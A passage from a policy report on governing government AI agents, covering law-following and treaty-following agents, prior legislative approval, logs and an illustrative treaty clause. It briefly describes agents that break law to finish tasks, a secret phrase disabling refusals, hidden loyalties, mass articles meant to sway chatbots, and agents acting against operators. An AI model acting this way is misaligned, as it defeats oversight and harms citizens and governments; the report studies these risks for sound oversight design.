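It is also unclear how an agent should decide whether an action is legal. If it relied on its own reading of the law, it might reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and act on them across a whole ministry. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer, with reservations, that the agent predict how a court would rule. The agent would have to ignore illegitimate ways of winning, such as bribing the judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a pardon. This approach could work for a welfare office, whose decisions often end up in court, but it works badly for the security services because many of the rules that bind them never come before a judge.

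When the law is unclear, the agent could consult a human lawyer. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it may sometimes take actions that turn out to be illegal, but don't settle how much risk is acceptable. Too much caution is also dangerous. The workshop report describes a weapon that wrongly refuses to fire at a lawful target, endangering the soldiers who rely on it. An air defence system can't wait for a lawyer the way a police agent can when it is unsure whether it may search someone's messages.

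A single judge's ruling could also change the behaviour of every government AI agent in a country at once, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest panels of randomly chosen judges. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. If agents had to follow these, a president could overcome an agent's refusal by getting government lawyers to declare the order legal. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress may require agents that would still refuse.

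Tests suggest that agents don't yet follow the law reliably. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) measured how often agents break EU law in response to harmless requests, and found that present training methods don't make them as legally reliable as they need to be. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tend to put finishing a task ahead of complying with American copyright law. Both tests concern carelessness more than obedience to a lawbreaker. The evidence on obedience is thinner but also discouraging. Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* (2026) found models "overly deferential to authority" when users asked for help evading authoritarian measures. Although helping a citizen is different from refusing a minister's unlawful order, a model that defers to whoever is in charge seems unlikely to do either.

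O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would therefore let Congress fund government AI agents only if the government first proves in a specified test that the agents follow the law. They might exempt low-risk work, such as writing leaflets for national parks. A useful test would resemble the one in *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), which puts agents in situations where finishing the task conflicts with regulations and then examines every step they took. Such a test could still miss a secret phrase that switches off an agent's refusals, or a hidden loyalty. The Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of a model with a hidden loyalty that overlooks intelligence incriminating whoever it favours.

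An AI agent that never broke the law could still do a lot of harm. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, concedes that "the law will always have gaps" and that clever AI systems will be good at finding them. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* gives an extreme example. Its author thinks it would not be clearly illegal to station autonomous drones in every country and let them decide whether to attack that country's leader.

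### Approval before use

O'Keefe's remedy for these gaps is prior legislative approval, in which the legislature examines particular systems before the government may use them. The procedure, designed for the US Congress, has five steps:

1. Congress lists protected use cases, which might include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence work and the deployment of troops at home.
2. It bans AI from those areas by default. Narrow AI may get standing permission, as may testing and development.
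3. The president submits a specific proposal, which describes the system, its safeguards, its operators, its purposes and the changes the government may later make.
4. The two branches negotiate, and Congress votes on the result as an ordinary law. It can add a sunset clause, so that permission expires unless Congress renews it.
5. Officials who knowingly use an unapproved system face civil and criminal penalties, and so do suppliers who knowingly help them.

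Lawmakers can judge one system more easily than they can write rules for every future one. O'Keefe compares this review to Senate hearings on senior appointments, because software that does the work of a whole department matters at least as much as the department's head.

Critics will object that Congress struggles to pass laws, and that a slow or hostile one could deprive the police of useful tools. O'Keefe calls the concern reasonable but thinks that automating the executive branch without more oversight would be disastrous. The proposal includes a research office for Congress, with separate staff for the majority and the minority, so that each party gets technical advice it trusts. When Congress can't agree today, the executive mostly does as it likes, but under O'Keefe's default ban an unapproved system would stay switched off.

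A loyal majority would be a bigger problem, because it could approve whatever the leader wanted. The scheme would be most useful in a case like South Korea's, where the opposition controlled the National Assembly when Yoon declared martial law. The standing permission for narrow AI is another weakness, since most surveillance systems with a documented record of abuse are narrow.

A treaty couldn't impose the American procedure on states with other constitutions. It could require approval from a body that the executive doesn't control, and let each state decide whether that body is a parliament, a court or a commission of judges like Britain's.

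### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* applies the idea of law-following agents to treaties. Each government's agents would obey its orders unless an order would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for provisions that its plan might breach and consider the plausible readings of each. If the text was unclear, it would consult related rules or past rulings. It would then estimate the likelihood of a breach and refuse if that exceeded the legal risk the treaty allowed.

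If a government's AI agent breaks a treaty on its own, the government will struggle to prove that it didn't order the breach, and its rivals may assume it did. Agents that refuse to break treaties would remove some of this suspicion, which could help two governments that both want to keep a promise. The proposal covers only governments' agents because companies can't make treaties, though a treaty could require its parties to pass similar rules for private agents.

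Two governments' AI agents might read the same treaty differently. By default, they would apply the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which starts from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. It also takes account of how the parties have applied the treaty since signing it. Each government would probably want its own agents to choose whichever defensible reading suited it best. A government could also publish masses of false material about how states apply the treaty, hoping agents would rely on it. One pro-Russian network of websites has produced as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence chatbots' answers.

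Alternatively, the parties could write special rules of interpretation into the treaty and set up an arbitral body whose rulings the agents would follow. The body could rule on hypothetical cases before the agents faced real ones. But governments would have to give an outside body great influence over their own forces, and in Geneva, Russia rejected even the word "negotiate".

Trust is probably a bigger obstacle than legal skill. AI-written submissions to a well-known international law competition for students received average to superior scores in 2025, but an agent's stated reasoning may not be what produced its decision. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that the parties could test the agents until satisfied with their answers, however the agents reach them. This is most useful to governments that intend to comply and fear accidents, since a government that intends to cheat could still deploy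 a different agent.

The law of state responsibility was written with human conduct in mind. A treaty could also fix this weakness by declaring that each state is responsible for what its AI agents do.

### Plainer duties

Other duties would work even if an AI agent had no understanding of law, because they fall on officials.

| Duty | What officials would do | Weak point | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
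| Register of uses | List each AI agent, its purpose and what it can access | Rivals would want the list | Show it only to a cleared inspector |
| Logs | Keep records that neither the agent nor its operators can alter | Nobody may read them | Require regular searches |
| Testing before deployment | Test the system with its real tools and permissions, and again after changes | Tests delay urgent work | Allow lighter tests for office tools |
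| Human command over force | Have an officer order each attack on people | The officer may sign without checking | Set a minimum number of staff per target |
| Incident notice | Warn affected states when an agent gets out of control | A warning may expose a secret operation | Report the effects and how to stop them, but not the purpose |

Some of these duties have support in the US Congress. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026). Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, think Congress's efforts still leave important gaps in civilian protection. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*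 calls for strong guardrails in the 2027 defence bill.

Another American proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would treat government and companies alike. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it in Congress in September 2026. It would create national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous AI agents on both government and corporate networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). A treaty could likewise cover shutdown with a common rule and reserve its special duties for governments to force, secrecy and political persecution.

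### An illustrative clause

The clause below is this report's own illustration. No government has proposed it, and lawyers would have to define its terms.

> **Use of AI by public authorities.** This article covers public authorities and anyone acting for them or on their orders. Each Party answers for its AI agents as it does for its officials. (1) *Banned uses.* No Party may use an automated system of any kind to choose people for surveillance, arrest or loss of benefits because of their lawful political activity, religion or ethnicity, or to stop a legislature, court or election authority from doing its work. (2) *Prior approval.* A body independent of the executive must approve any AI agent that directs armed units, uses weapons or enters other people's computer networks without permission. It must also approve any frontier AI system that the security services use to list people to investigate,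 detain or attack. Each approval specifies the system's purpose, access and permitted changes, rests on test results, and lapses after two years. An officer must order every attack on people. (3) *Open records.* Each Party keeps a register of its AI agents and of all systems that need approval, with logs that their operators cannot alter. An inspector with security clearance, whom the executive cannot dismiss, may read both at any time. (4) *Incident notice.* Each Party searches these logs every week for agents that have acted against their operators' intentions. It tells any affected state within 72 hours of discovering an incident, or at once if armed units are involved. (5) *Emergency exemption.* If waiting for approval would endanger lives, the head of government may authorise a use in writing for up to 72 hours, and must tell the inspector immediately. The approving body reviews the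 decision within 14 days. The exemption lifts only the need for prior approval, and does not permit force inside the Party's own territory except against another state's armed forces.

The bans cover all automated systems because persecution, as in Xinjiang, doesn't require frontier AI. The weekly search prevents a ministry from avoiding its duty to notify by not looking.

The emergency exemption is narrower than the national security clause in the Council of Europe's convention, because a government has to declare that it is using the exemption and another body reviews the decision. But a coup can succeed or fail in far less than 72 hours, and the vote in Seoul came within three. The exemption therefore doesn't cover the use of force at home, except against a foreign army, because an invaded country has to fight on its own soil. A leader could falsely claim that protesters were foreign soldiers,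 but would have to make that claim in writing to an inspector.

### The clause applied to the four users

| User | Duties under the clause | Tighter than for a private user? | Wrong or unclear result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare office | Ban on political selection, open records, incident notice | Yes, but without prior approval | A claimant has no protection against an ordinary mistake |
| Domestic intelligence unit | All four parts | Yes, throughout | The ban might cover spying on foreign politicians |
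| Defence ministry | All four parts | Yes, though private users have no comparable powers | One signature might cover a thousand targets |
| Bank | None for its own screening, perhaps all four for screening the state requires | It is the private user in the comparison | The duties depend on which agency receives its reports |

The welfare office would have to register its agent and open the logs to an inspector, who could then find out whether officials had told it to be stricter with opposition supporters. A claimant the agent refused by mistake would gain nothing, because the clause sets no standard of accuracy and gives no right of appeal. European law gives her more protection. A treaty could add such rights, but it should then extend them to the bank's customers too.

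A government could also avoid the need for approval by moving its list of suspects from the intelligence unit to the tax authority. Negotiators could prevent this by defining security services according to the work they do, but then a city's welfare fraud team might need a vote in parliament before trying a tool like SlimmeCheck. A lighter form of approval for local offices would be more sensible.

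The clause would affect the domestic intelligence unit most, because the present AI treaty lets governments leave such units out entirely. An independent body would approve the system that compiles the unit's list, though not each name on it. An inspector would have to judge whether politics influenced the choice of names. The model can produce a political list without data on anyone's party, because attendance at certain meetings can serve as a substitute. The inspector could rerun the model with such details changed and see whether the same names came out.

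The ban conflicts with foreign intelligence work, because agencies spy on foreign politicians partly for their politics, and governments won't give that up. Limiting the ban to people inside the state's own territory would make it acceptable to the agencies but leave out exiles whom a government pursues abroad. The clause also doesn't cover lists compiled by an ally's model, so it would need to mention lists a state receives as well as those it makes.

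At the defence ministry, the independent body would have to approve the agent before it sent any orders. If the agent then ordered a unit across a disputed border, the ministry would have to warn the neighbouring state at once, while officers were still recalling the unit. The clause also handles Emil Michael's example of an approaching drone swarm fairly well. Shooting down drones with nobody on board isn't an attack on people, so an approved system could fire without a separate order. An approaching bomber has a crew, so an officer might have to approve the defence against a whole raid with a single order.

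But if one order can cover a whole raid, an officer could also use one order for a thousand targets on the ground. If the clause instead required ten minutes of checking for each ground target, a thousand targets a day would take 167 hours, or 21 officers on eight-hour shifts. That is about the pace of the first day in Iran. At the 20 seconds that analysts reportedly spent on each Lavender recommendation, one officer could check all thousand in under six hours. Adding 21 officers would roughly double the team in the Maven exercise, but it would still be far smaller than the team it matched. Difficult targets would need far more than ten minutes, but an army could still properly check most targets.

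The clause would impose no duty on the bank when it screens customers for its own purposes, but it covers screening that the state orders, including money-laundering checks. British banks report their suspicions to the National Crime Agency, a law enforcement body, while American banks report to a bureau of the Treasury. The same screening with the same model might therefore need prior approval in Britain but not in the United States. A standing approval for ordinary money-laundering checks would remove the difference, as long as it didn't extend to new purposes such as reporting donations to opposition parties.

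If the bank closed the accounts of government critics on its own initiative, the clause wouldn't apply. Its customers would need a law against political discrimination by banks, which should apply equally to state-owned banks.
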